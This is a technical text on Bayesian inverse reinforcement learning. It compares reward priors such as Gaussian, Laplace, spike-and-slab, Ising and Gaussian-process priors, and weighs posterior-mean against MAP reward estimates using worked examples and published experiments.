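Among equivalent rewards, the Gaussian prior favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, here (1, −1), as the previous section showed. With σ = 1, that point has e ≈ 2.7 times the density of (2, 0), even though only (2, 0) contains a negligible reward. The Gaussian prior suits a world where all rewards are modest. It fits the stated reason badly, because it tends to spread a preference over several rewards instead of concentrating it in one.

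The Laplace density, in its standard form, is

p(r) = exp(−|r|/b) / (2b).

The Laplace density falls with the sum of the absolute values of the rewards instead of the sum of their squares. (The version printed in the 2007 paper integrates to 2 instead of 1.) Between (2, 0) and (0, −2), any increase in r₁ comes with an equal decrease in the size of r₂, so |r₁| + |r₂| stays at 2 and the density is constant. Beyond either end, both rewards grow in size and the density falls. There is therefore no single most probable reward, and an algorithm that searches for one may return (2, 0), (1, −1) or (0.3, −1.7), depending on where it starts. With b = 1, two thirds of the posterior probability lies between those two ends, and only 13 per cent lies where one of the rewards is within 0.1 of zero.

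The Laplace prior is known for giving sparse answers because, in regression, it often makes the most probable coefficients exactly zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses the same idea, adding a penalty on the sum of absolute rewards to make the reward function as sparse as possible. Points with equal |r₁| + |r₂| form a diamond, and in regression the most probable coefficients usually lie at a corner, where one of them is zero. Here the line of equivalent rewards runs parallel to a side of the diamond, so it doesn't single out a corner.

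With three actions, the Laplace prior does single out a reward, though not a very sparse one. Suppose the advantages are 0, −2 and −5, still with one state and γ = 0. Behaviour determines the rewards only up to an added constant. The Laplace prior favours the constant that minimises the sum of absolute rewards, which makes the middle reward zero and gives (2, 0, −3). The Gaussian prior makes the average zero instead, which gives (2.33, 0.33, −2.67). In general, the most probable reward in such a problem has median zero under a Laplace prior and mean zero under a Gaussian prior. If all the advantages differ, no constant can make more than one action's reward zero, whichever prior is used.

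### Beta priors

In planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few goal states to have high ones. They represent this with a Beta distribution that has peaks at both ends of the range. The normalized density is

p(r) = 1 / (π√(r(Rmax − r))), for r between 0 and Rmax.

With a Beta prior on [0, 3], the posterior includes only rewards with r₂ between 0 and 1. Its density is lowest at the midpoint, (2.5, 0.5), and rises to infinity at (2, 0) and (3, 1), where one of the two rewards reaches a bound. About 41 per cent of the posterior probability lies within 0.1 of one of these two points. The reward (1, −1), which the Gaussian prior favours, has probability zero because this Beta prior excludes negative rewards.

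One of the two peaks exists only because the range ends at 3. On [0, 4], the peaks are at (2, 0) and (4, 2). The density is also symmetric, so a state's reward is as likely to be in the top tenth of the range as in the bottom tenth (20 per cent each). A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would express the belief that goals are rare, which this one doesn't, and a shifted range would allow the negative rewards that Ramachandran and Amir mention.

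### Priors that allow exact zeros

Gaussian, Laplace and Beta priors are continuous, so they give probability zero to any reward being exactly 0. A spike-and-slab prior can express the belief that many rewards are exactly 0, because it sets each reward to 0 with some probability (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab).

A spike-and-slab prior might independently set each reward to zero with probability one half and otherwise draw it from a zero-mean Gaussian slab with standard deviation 2. If r₁ − r₂ = 2, then either r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0, or r₁ = 0 and r₂ = −2, or both rewards come from the slab. The first two cases each have a weight of 0.25 × 0.121 = 0.030, where 0.121 is the slab's density at ±2. The third has a weight of 0.25 × 0.110 = 0.027, where 0.110 is the density of a difference of 2 between two slab draws. The two sparse reward pairs therefore share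 69 per cent of the posterior, about 34 per cent each.

That percentage falls to 51 per cent if the slab's standard deviation is 1, and to 5 per cent if it is 0.5, because a narrow slab makes a single reward of size 2 very improbable. For any slab that is symmetric around zero, "action 1 is worth 2" and "action 2 is worth −2" remain equally probable.

This table compares the five priors, all after unlimited observation of the same choices.

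| Prior on each reward | Favoured rewards (r₁, r₂) | r₂, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−3, 3] | none between (3, 1) and (−1, −3) | −1.00 ± 1.15 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | (1, −1) | −1.00 ± 0.71 |
| Laplace, b = 1 | all between (2, 0) and (0, −2) | −1.00 ± 1.03 |
| Beta on [0, 3] | (2, 0) and (3, 1) | 0.50 ± 0.35 |
| Spike-and-slab | (2, 0) and (0, −2) | −1.00 ± 1.15 |

Four of the priors have the same posterior mean because each of them is symmetric around zero and treats the two actions alike.

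### How much does sparsity settle?

In a world with n states, the demonstrator's behaviour leaves the value V(s) of each state free. We can usually choose these n values to make any n of the rewards zero, whatever the demonstrator did. In the two-room world, this works for all six pairs of rewards. The last column of the table gives each reward's share of the posterior under the same spike-and-slab prior.

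| Interpretation | R(cold, stay) | R(cold, switch) | R(warm, stay) | R(warm, switch) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being warm is good | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Being cold is bad | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Ending a step warm is good | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 13% |
| Ending a step cold is bad | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 13% |
| Staying is good when warm, bad when cold | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 8% |
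| Switching is good when cold, bad when warm | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | < 0.001% |

The remaining 39 per cent goes to rewards with one zero or none. A reward's share is larger when its nonzero values are small, and also when those values have little effect on the advantages, since a wider range of values then produces nearly the same behaviour. Under the Laplace prior, the single most probable reward in this world is the one in the fifth row, which has the smallest sum of absolute values. This reward is almost the same as the centre of the Gaussian posterior from the previous section (−0.47, 0.02, 0.47, −0.02). The spike-and-slab prior gives the fifth-row reward a smaller share than each of the first four.

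Sparsity is more informative when the class contains a reward with many more zeros than n. In a grid world with 100 states and 4 actions, any behaviour is usually compatible with a reward that has 100 zeros among its 400 entries. A reward of 1 for being in one goal square is nonzero only for the four actions there, so it has 396 zeros, and few equivalent rewards have nearly as many. Some ambiguity remains, though. If moves always succeed and the goal is away from the walls, a reward of γ for each move into the goal square is equivalent and also has 396 zeros, because it is nonzero only for one move from each of the four neighbouring squares.

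An experiment in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper shows that a preference for sparsity can help when the true reward is sparse. They inferred rewards from 10 to 10,000 demonstrated trajectories, with ten repetitions, and limited the rewards' size as measured either by the sum of their absolute values or by another norm. Limiting the sum of absolute values brought the inferred reward much closer to the expert's than the other limit did, after allowing for an added constant. They expect that this is because the limit encourages sparsity, and conclude that the choice of norm matters. The result doesn't show that such a limit would help when the expert's reward isn't sparse.

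### The Ising prior for adventure games

All the priors so far treat rewards as independent. Ramachandran and Amir also built one that doesn't, for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no features describes each state, including the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Neighbours will often have similar rewards because, for instance, it makes no difference whether the door is locked once the agent has picked up the treasure chest. To express this, Ramachandran and Amir borrowed the Ising model from the physics of magnets:

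P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets the strength of the coupling and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

In the physical model each site takes only the values +1 and −1. If rewards can instead take any real value, the exponent grows without limit in some direction for any J other than 0, so the density has no finite integral. The prior therefore needs bounds, and it favours rewards close to them. Suppose the two action rewards are neighbours bounded between −3 and 3, with J = −1 and H = 0. The density is then proportional to exp(r₁r₂). Among rewards with r₁ − r₂ = 2, it is highest at (3, 1) and (−1, −3), where it is e⁴ ≈ 55 times its lowest value, at (1, −1). The coupling favours rewards that have the same sign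 and are as large in magnitude as possible, which reverses the preference of the independent Gaussian prior.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on games they generated by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base. They ran Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors on problems of different sizes, plotted up to 1,000, and compared the reward loss, which measures how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones. They report significantly lower loss with the Ising prior, but they show the result only as a graph and don't give the values of J and H.

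This is evidence that a prior which fits the domain brings the inferred rewards closer to the truth, but the test favoured the Ising prior because its designers chose games in which they expected neighbouring states to have correlated rewards. Where the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the reward, the estimate comes from the prior. A prior that resembles the way the games were built will therefore lower the reward loss, even if nothing more is learned from the demonstrator. A harder test would include games whose rewards change abruptly between neighbouring states. It would also report whether the better reward estimates led to better play, which this comparison does not.

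### Gaussian-process priors

A correlated Gaussian prior expresses similarity between rewards without pushing them towards the bounds. In 2011 Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, gave the vector of state rewards a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They assumed a demonstrator who never errs, so the posterior is this Gaussian cut off at the edges of the reward optimality region. Its most probable reward minimizes

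½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)

subject to the linear inequalities for optimality, which is a convex quadratic program and thus easy to solve. The choice of μ needs care. If μ = 0, the density rises all the way to r = 0, where every policy is optimal. Strict inequalities exclude that point but allow rewards as close to it as one likes, so the program needs a nonzero μ or a required margin to give a meaningful answer.

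For large state spaces, Qiao and Beling replace Σ with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel function gives the covariance between any two of these values. Observations in some states then affect the estimated rewards of similar states that the demonstrator never visited.

Qiao and Beling's grid-world experiment compared their Gaussian-prior and Gaussian-process methods with Ng and Russell's linear-programming method. When the observer saw the complete policy, all three methods found rewards whose optimal policy matched it. On a 30 × 30 grid, an agent learning from these rewards took an average of 75 seconds to find a policy with the Ng and Russell reward, 64 with the Gaussian prior and 35 with the Gaussian process. Qiao and Beling suggest that their methods tend to shape the reward, which gives the learner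 extra feedback. Rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore differ in how useful they are in practice, but learning speed is not evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

Also in 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, modelled the reward as a function of features x of the state and used the kernel

k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

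where v is the overall variance and λⱼ the weight of feature j. States that agree on all heavily weighted features get similar rewards. A feature with a weight near zero hardly affects the reward. The prior therefore favours, among equivalent rewards, those that vary smoothly with the features that matter.

We can see the effect in the two-room world by treating the choice of action as a feature. The smaller its weight, the more strongly the prior correlates the two rewards within a room. The table shows the centre of the posterior for different correlations, with the rooms independent of each other. As before, all rewards have mean 0 and equal variance.

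| Correlation within a room | R(cold, stay) | R(cold, switch) | R(warm, stay) | R(warm, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.22 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four rows explain the behaviour exactly. At a correlation of 0, the demonstrator seems to care mainly about staying in the right room, while at a correlation of 1 it seems to care only about which room it is in.

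Levine and colleagues learn the kernel's feature weights from the demonstrations, but this does not let the data decide between equivalent rewards. The data can only favour a kernel that makes the observed advantages more probable. The observer then adopts the way that kernel spreads probability among equivalent rewards, which no observation has tested. Learning the kernel also means that the quantity Levine and colleagues maximize can grow without limit if the feature weights and rewards shrink to zero together. They prevent this with a further prior on the kernel's parameters, and add a penalty that encourages most feature weights to be small.

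"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" compares a Gaussian-process reward with several alternatives, including a linear reward model with and without a Laplace prior on its weights. The main test was a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells both within 3 cells of one colour and within 2 cells of another, negative in cells within 3 cells of the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. Other colours did not affect the reward. Each method was scored by how much value was lost by following the policy that was optimal for its inferred reward, both in the original grid and in four new ones. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian-process reward did as well as the true reward. The Laplace prior improved the linear model, but no set of linear weights could represent this reward. In a driving simulator with discrete features, the Gaussian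 process was only modestly better on the original roads but much better on new ones.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the prior, because the Gaussian process could also represent rewards that the linear models couldn't. Levine and colleagues say that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they would expect comparable results if good linear features were known. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) later reported that a linear version needed fewer demonstrations when suitable features were available, while a Gaussian-process version worked with much less expressive features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) stacks several Gaussian processes to learn the features too. Gaussian-process priors remain a standard choice, and the review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for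 Agent Decision Making* (2025) uses one to introduce Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

Sparsity can also apply to changes in the reward over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies an agent whose reward may differ at every step, such as an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then heads home. It assumes the task has a fixed end, the observer knows the transition probabilities, and the agent is soft-optimal. Without a further assumption, a constant reward and one that changes at every step may explain the behaviour equally well.

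Shehab and colleagues first assume that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, marks a change where that stretch begins, and repeats from there. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

More than one reward can have this smallest number of changes, because adding one constant to all rewards before a change and another to all rewards after it affects neither the behaviour nor the number of changes. At best, the rewards are unique up to one constant per stretch. Even that requires the stretches to be long enough, and the transitions varied enough, to identify an unchanging reward up to a constant, as with the deadlines discussed earlier. A stretch of a single step leaves one free number per state.

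The method also needs very precise knowledge of the policy. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 time steps, in which the reward changed five times, and repeated the test with ten reward functions. Given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, it found all five changes at the right times. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. With less data, more policies fit the observations, so the preference for few changes removes real ones.

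Shehab and colleagues also assume that the rewards at every time step are weighted sums of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know. A matrix with one column of rewards per time step then has low rank. Minimizing the rank directly is hard, so they minimize the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It replaces rank in the same way that the sum of absolute values replaces the number of nonzero entries. Here they don't prove that the method finds the lowest rank or a unique reward.

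The evidence for this method comes from an experiment in which the true reward had two features, for a home square and a water square, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered both features well after the researchers aligned its estimates with the true features and removed differences in offset and scale. They then computed optimal policies for the inferred reward in two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave, and measured how well these policies predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. In the grid with barriers, the average log-likelihood was −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 and −1.355 for two earlier methods. In the other grid, it was −1.244, against −1.222 for the true reward and −1.278 for the better of the earlier methods. The experiment was designed so that the low-rank assumption held, and the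 method started from the exact policy.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the logarithms of the action probabilities, rather than the rewards, are low-rank. Demonstrations can contradict this assumption because they reveal the action probabilities. The assumption can't favour one equivalent reward over another, because equivalent rewards have identical action probabilities.

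## Should one report the most probable reward or the average reward?

A posterior spreads probability over many rewards, but a robot needs one policy, and readers of a study usually want to see one reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the two usual summaries. The posterior-mean reward is the average of all rewards, weighted by their posterior probability. The MAP reward is the one with the highest posterior density. The two are the same when the posterior is Gaussian, but they can be far apart and lead to different policies when it is skewed or has several peaks.

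### The argument for the average

Ramachandran and Amir choose the summary by asking what a wrong answer costs. If the aim is to get close to the true reward numbers, the average minimizes the expected squared error. If the aim is to act well, the cost is the value lost by following a policy π when the true reward is R:

L(R, π) = ‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖ₚ

The vector inside the norm has one entry per state. With p = 1 the norm adds up the losses over states, with p = 2 it takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and with p = ∞ it takes the largest. They claim in Theorem 3 that, for every p, the policy that is optimal for the posterior-mean reward minimizes the expected loss.

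The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward: V^π(s) = w(s,π)·R, where w(s,π) contains the discounted visit counts for each state. The expected value of π is therefore w(s,π)·E[R], the value π would have if the average reward were the true one. An optimal policy for E[R] maximizes this expected value in every state. Since V*(R) does not depend on π, the same policy also minimizes the expected loss in every state.

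This completes the proof for p = 1, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The argument doesn't extend to other norms, because the expected norm then also depends on whether losses in different states occur together. A small counterexample has two states, X and Y, with γ = 0 and two equally probable rewards.

| | X, action a | X, action b | Y, action c | Y, action d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
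| Reward R₁ | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward R₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The average reward recommends a in X and d in Y. This policy loses 1 in Y if R₁ is true and 1 in X if R₂ is true, so its expected loss is 1 under every norm. Choosing a and c instead loses nothing under R₁, but loses 1 in X and 1.1 in Y under R₂. Its expected loss is 1.05 for p = 1, but only 0.74 for p = 2 and 0.55 for p = ∞. So the theorem is false for these norms. (Ramachandran and Amir use rewards that depend only on the state, but the example carries over if each action leads to a final state of its own and γ is positive.)

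The average reward is the right one to plan with when the loss is a weighted sum of losses over states, such as the expected loss from a random starting state. This is the case that matters most in practice. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* extends the result to an agent that plans in a different environment, with new transitions, a new discount factor and a limit on some cost, because value is still linear in the reward there. However, the average is optimal in expectation under the observer's own posterior, which depends on how the prior distributes probability among equivalent rewards.

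### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim object that the average includes rewards whose optimal policies contradict the demonstrations, so the optimal policy for the average can contradict them too. Their example is a chain of five states, s₁ to s₅, with γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always leads to s₁. The true rewards of the states are (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the best policy is to take a₁ everywhere, which tends to move the agent towards s₅. The observer sees optimal actions in all five states and knows that the three middle rewards are 0. It has to infer only R(s₁) and R(s₅), which are both between 0 and 1.

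Which action is best depends only on the ratio of R(s₁) to R(s₅). To find where the policy first changes, suppose that a move past either end of the chain leaves the agent where it is. Taking a₂ in s₁ then means staying there forever, which is worth 10 R(s₁). The two actions tie in s₁ when s₂ is also worth 10 R(s₁). In that case, the equation for V gives s₃, s₄ and s₅ values of 11.9, 15.3 and 20.4 times R(s₁). The equation for s₅ gives R(s₅) = 0.46 V(s₅) − 0.36 V(s₄), which is 3.88 R(s₁), so a₁ is optimal in every state when R(s₁) is at most 0.26 times R(s₅). The same method gives the other thresholds.

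| R(s₁) / R(s₅) | States where a₂ is optimal |
|---|---|
| below 0.26 | none |
| 0.26 to 0.32 | s₁ |
| 0.32 to 0.40 | s₁ and s₂ |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | s₁, s₂ and s₃ |
| above 0.60 | all five |

Choi and Kim first use Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1, centred on the true values of 0.1 for R(s₁) and 1 for R(s₅). The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward then wrongly takes a₂ in s₁. With a uniform prior, it takes a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. The MAP reward gives the correct policy under both priors.

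They stress that the average fails even though the prior mean is the true reward, but the two are equal only before the bounds apply. Cutting the two Gaussians off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54, and with those rewards a₂ is optimal in all five states. So the observer starts with a badly wrong average and has five observations to correct it.

Those observations carry little information about s₁. At the true reward, a₁ is better than a₂ there by only 0.11, so a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 would choose it 53 per cent of the time. Numerical integration with β = 1, a uniform prior and one observation per state gives a posterior mean of about (0.25, 0.64). The ratio of its two components is 0.38, which agrees with the two errors that Choi and Kim report. The rewards that make a₁ optimal everywhere have 13 per cent of the prior probability and about half of the posterior probability,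 and the other half moves the posterior mean outside this set.

The MAP reward under the uniform prior is (0, 1) for any β, because lowering R(s₁) and raising R(s₅) never makes the observed actions less likely. It gives the right policy, but only because the likelihood is highest at that corner of the allowed square. It would mislead an observer who wanted to know whether s₁ has any reward of its own.

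### Why an average of consistent rewards stays consistent

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the objection, saying that the average includes possibly infinitely many inconsistent rewards. But their effect on the average depends on how much probability they have, not on how many there are, since any region with positive area contains infinitely many rewards.

If every reward in the posterior lies in the reward optimality region, the average does too. The region is defined by linear inequalities HR ≤ 0, where the matrix H is fixed for the demonstrator's policy, so H E[R] = E[HR] ≤ 0. In the chain, if the demonstrator were known never to err, the posterior would include only rewards with a ratio below 0.26. The uniform prior would then give an average of (0.09, 0.67), which has a ratio of 0.13.

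Rewards that are equivalent under the Boltzmann likelihood also form a convex class. They have the form A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], with the same A and different V. Averaging them changes only V, so the average reward gives the demonstrator exactly the same choice probabilities. With unlimited data and a known β, the posterior mean therefore fits the behaviour perfectly under any prior for which the mean exists. If β is unknown, the rewards also differ in scale, but averaging still multiplies the advantages by a positive number, so the best actions stay the same. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves a related result: when the model of the demonstrator is correct, a policy optimal for the paper's average reward is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment.

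Choi and Kim's objection is thus about limited data and a likelihood that allows for errors. Both leave some probability on rewards with other optimal policies, and the average of rewards from regions with different optimal policies can fall in any of those regions. Acting on the average may still be sensible, because a policy that departs from the demonstrations can have the lowest expected loss when the observer isn't sure that the demonstrated actions were best.

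When the demonstrator never errs, the MAP reward can fail to single out the demonstrated policy. Under Qiao and Beling's truncated Gaussian, if the prior mean lies outside the optimality region, the MAP reward lies on the region's boundary, where the demonstrated policy ties with another. For example, suppose a demonstrator always picks action 1 in a problem with one state and two actions, whose rewards have independent Gaussian priors with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The MAP reward is (0.5, 0.5), which makes both actions optimal. The average reward is about (0.92, 0.08), which clearly favours action 1.

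### The gridworld and racetrack results

Choi and Kim also compared the two summaries in grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, divided into blocks that each had one reward weight. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and the discount factor was 0.99. They averaged the results over ten training sets, each with ten trajectories of 50 steps. "Reward error" is the distance between the inferred and the true weights, and "value loss" is how much less the resulting policy earns than the expert under the true reward.

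| Prior | Grid, number of weights | Reward error, average | Reward error, MAP | Value loss, average | Value loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 × 24, 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24, 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32, 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32, 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| True Gaussian | 24 × 24, 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
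| True Gaussian | 24 × 24, 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| True Gaussian | 32 × 32, 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| True Gaussian | 32 × 32, 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim write that the MAP reward was consistently better on both measures, but this holds only under the Gaussian prior, and mostly by small margins. Under the uniform prior, the MAP reward had a larger reward error in all four comparisons and a larger value loss in one. A likely reason for the large reward errors, also seen in the chain, is that larger rewards fit better when the demonstrator makes few visible mistakes, and a uniform prior does not penalize them within its bounds.

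A better reward estimate often came with a worse policy. In three of the four comparisons under a uniform prior, the average reward was closer to the true weights than the most probable reward, but its policy lost more value. In the smallest problem, replacing the uniform prior with the true one reduced the average's reward error from 3.27 to 0.86 but raised its value loss from 1.38 to 2.21. This can happen because distance between weights counts errors in every direction equally, including directions that hardly affect which action is best.

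The Gaussian rows are puzzling given Theorem 3. If the true rewards come from the prior and the likelihood is right, no other summary can beat the exact average in expected squared error or expected value loss. Yet the MAP reward did better in all eight comparisons. One reason may be that the experts followed optimal policies while the likelihood assumed Boltzmann errors. The averages also came from a sampler that needed many iterations to converge and has no results for the largest problems. Chance may also have contributed, and Choi and Kim give no error bars for these figures. The table is therefore evidence that their gradient method worked better than that sampler on these problems, but weaker evidence that the MAP reward is a better summary than the average.

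Their second experiment was a racetrack with 3,150 states. An expert who liked speed had a weight of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for driving fast on the track. The priors had standard deviation 1 and were centred on 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. The estimated weight on speed was 0.32 in the average reward and 0.29 in the most probable (MAP) reward, both about three times too high. Even this small difference between the estimates affected the driving. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25 and the average-reward policy in 33, because the average-reward policy spent longer driving fast on the track. For an expert who preferred driving slowly, both estimates produced the expert's policy.

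### Weaknesses of the most probable reward

The most probable (MAP) reward depends on the coordinates used to write the posterior. Suppose a positive reward weight r has posterior density e^(−r). The most probable weight is 0. If another researcher with the same beliefs about the demonstrator works with log r instead, the density gains a factor of r and peaks at r = 1.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the natural alternative to using rewards as coordinates is to use optimal Q-values. As the derivation of the two-factor posterior showed, this change of coordinates multiplies the density by a determinant that depends on the optimal policy. In the two-room world with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 for rewards under which staying is always best and 0.19 for rewards under which switching is always best. Suppose limited data leave one peak in each of these regions, and the peak for staying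 is ten times as high when we measure density over rewards. When we measure density over Q-values, the peak for switching is 1.9 times as high as the peak for staying, so the optimal action under the MAP estimate changes from staying to switching in both rooms.

The average also depends on the choice of coordinates, since averaging Q-values and converting the result back to a reward usually doesn't give the average reward. But the proof of Theorem 3 gives a reason to average the reward itself, because value is linear in the reward and a policy's expected loss is the same in any coordinates. The MAP reward has no comparable justification unless only an exactly correct estimate counts, which is an odd criterion for a continuous quantity.

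A MAP reward may also not be unique. The Laplace prior in the two-action example gave a segment of equally probable rewards, and the uniform prior gives every equivalent reward within its bounds the same density. Ramachandran and Amir add that posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have several peaks, which makes the highest one a poor representative. The highest peak can be narrow and contain little probability. A gradient search like Choi and Kim's may also stop at a lower peak. They acknowledge this but argue that such local solutions still do better than the average in practice, because they generally lie in the right optimality region.

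In high dimensions, the most probable reward can be very different from almost all rewards drawn from the posterior. If the posterior has 100 independent positive weights, each with density e^(−r), the MAP estimate sets them all to 0, so their sum is 0. Draws from the same distribution have sums of about 100, give or take 10. The average sets every weight to 1, so its sum is 100. In a Gaussian posterior, the average is as untypical as the peak because they are the same point. In the grid world with 100 states and 4 actions, unlimited data leave 100 directions of the reward unconstrained, and under a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, typical draws lie about 10 units from that point.

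### Planning with the average, and describing the demonstrator

In more recent experiments, the average reward worked well when it was computed accurately. In their 2026 paper on Q-based variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues tested policies on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. The policy for the posterior mean scored 75.4 when they computed the posterior with an accurate but slow sampler, and 70.8 with their faster approximation. With AVRIL, an older approximation, it scored −22.2, worse than acting at random. So when the average reward performs poorly in an experiment, the cause may be the method used to compute it.

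The same experiment illustrates the kind of optimality that Theorem 3 guarantees. Averaged over the posterior, the mean-reward policy scored 112.1 and the truly optimal policy 64.0, even though the mean-reward policy did worse under the true reward. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the truly optimal policy enters unvisited squares where the posterior still allows bad rewards. Bajgar and colleagues did not test a MAP policy, so we can't tell from their results which summary is better.

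Planning with the average also ignores how uncertain a reward is. In a smaller example from the same paper, the agent can reach its goal through a square of unknown reward or go around it. Under the mean reward, going through has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2, so the agent goes through. A risk-averse planner would go around, giving up an amount of expected return that depends on the prior.

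The average reward can be quite uninformative about what the demonstrator cares about. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calculates it exactly for a prior that treats positive and negative state values alike. For a demonstrator who never errs, the average is, up to offset and scale, a reward of 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for the other actions. In an unvisited state, every action gets the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. If the demonstrator visits every state, this is the reward described at the start, from which an observer learns little about what the demonstrator wants. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the average is proportional to the advantage, because V averages out to zero. The spike-and-slab prior causes a similar problem in the two-action example. Its posterior mean is (1, −1), although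 "action 1 is worth 2" and "action 2 is worth −2" together have 69 per cent of the probability. A robot in that setting can safely plan with (1, −1), but a psychologist should report the two explanations and their probabilities.

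## Which priors are hidden in normalization constraints and regularizers?

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often narrow down the equivalent rewards before they mention a prior, by fixing one action's reward at zero, scaling the weights to length 1 or bounding every reward by some Rmax. They usually present this step as harmless. In Bayesian terms, each step gives zero prior probability to every reward outside a chosen set. If the set contains exactly one reward from each equivalence class, the step puts all of p(V | A) on a single V, and no behaviour can contradict that choice. If the set misses some classes, the step also limits which demonstrators the observer can describe.

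### A reference action worth zero

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models usually fix the reward of one action in each state, most often at zero. Kang calls it the anchor action and proves that, for a soft-optimal agent in a world with known transitions and discount factor, it identifies all the other rewards. The argument carries over to a Boltzmann demonstrator. Setting the reward of the anchor action a₀ to zero in R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] gives

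V(s) = −A(s,a₀) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows a₀.

This is the value equation of an agent that always takes a₀ and receives reward −A(s,a₀) at each step, so it has exactly one solution. Behaviour determines A, the equation then determines V, and A and V together determine R.

The result depends heavily on which action serves as the anchor. For the two-room demonstrator with β = 2, three possible choices give these rewards:

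| Action worth zero | R(cold, stay) | R(cold, switch) | R(warm, stay) | R(warm, switch) | V(warm) − V(cold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Switching | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Whichever ends in the cold | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. The first is the one to which the spike-and-slab prior gave less than 0.001 per cent probability. Under the first reward, the demonstrator would much rather start in the cold room; under the second, it would prefer the warm room; and under the third, it would have no preference. With unlimited data, an observer who uses any one of these anchors reports the corresponding reward with no uncertainty. The independent Gaussian prior, by contrast, left R(cold, switch) at 0.02 ± 0.87.

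Kang describes the anchor as "a normalization, not a restriction". That is true of behaviour, because every class of behaviourally equivalent rewards contains exactly one anchored reward. But the inferred reward values are meaningful only if the anchor's payoff is actually known. In Rust's bus-engine study, which Kang uses as an example, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model specification includes the cost of a new engine, so the anchor is an informative prior with a good source.

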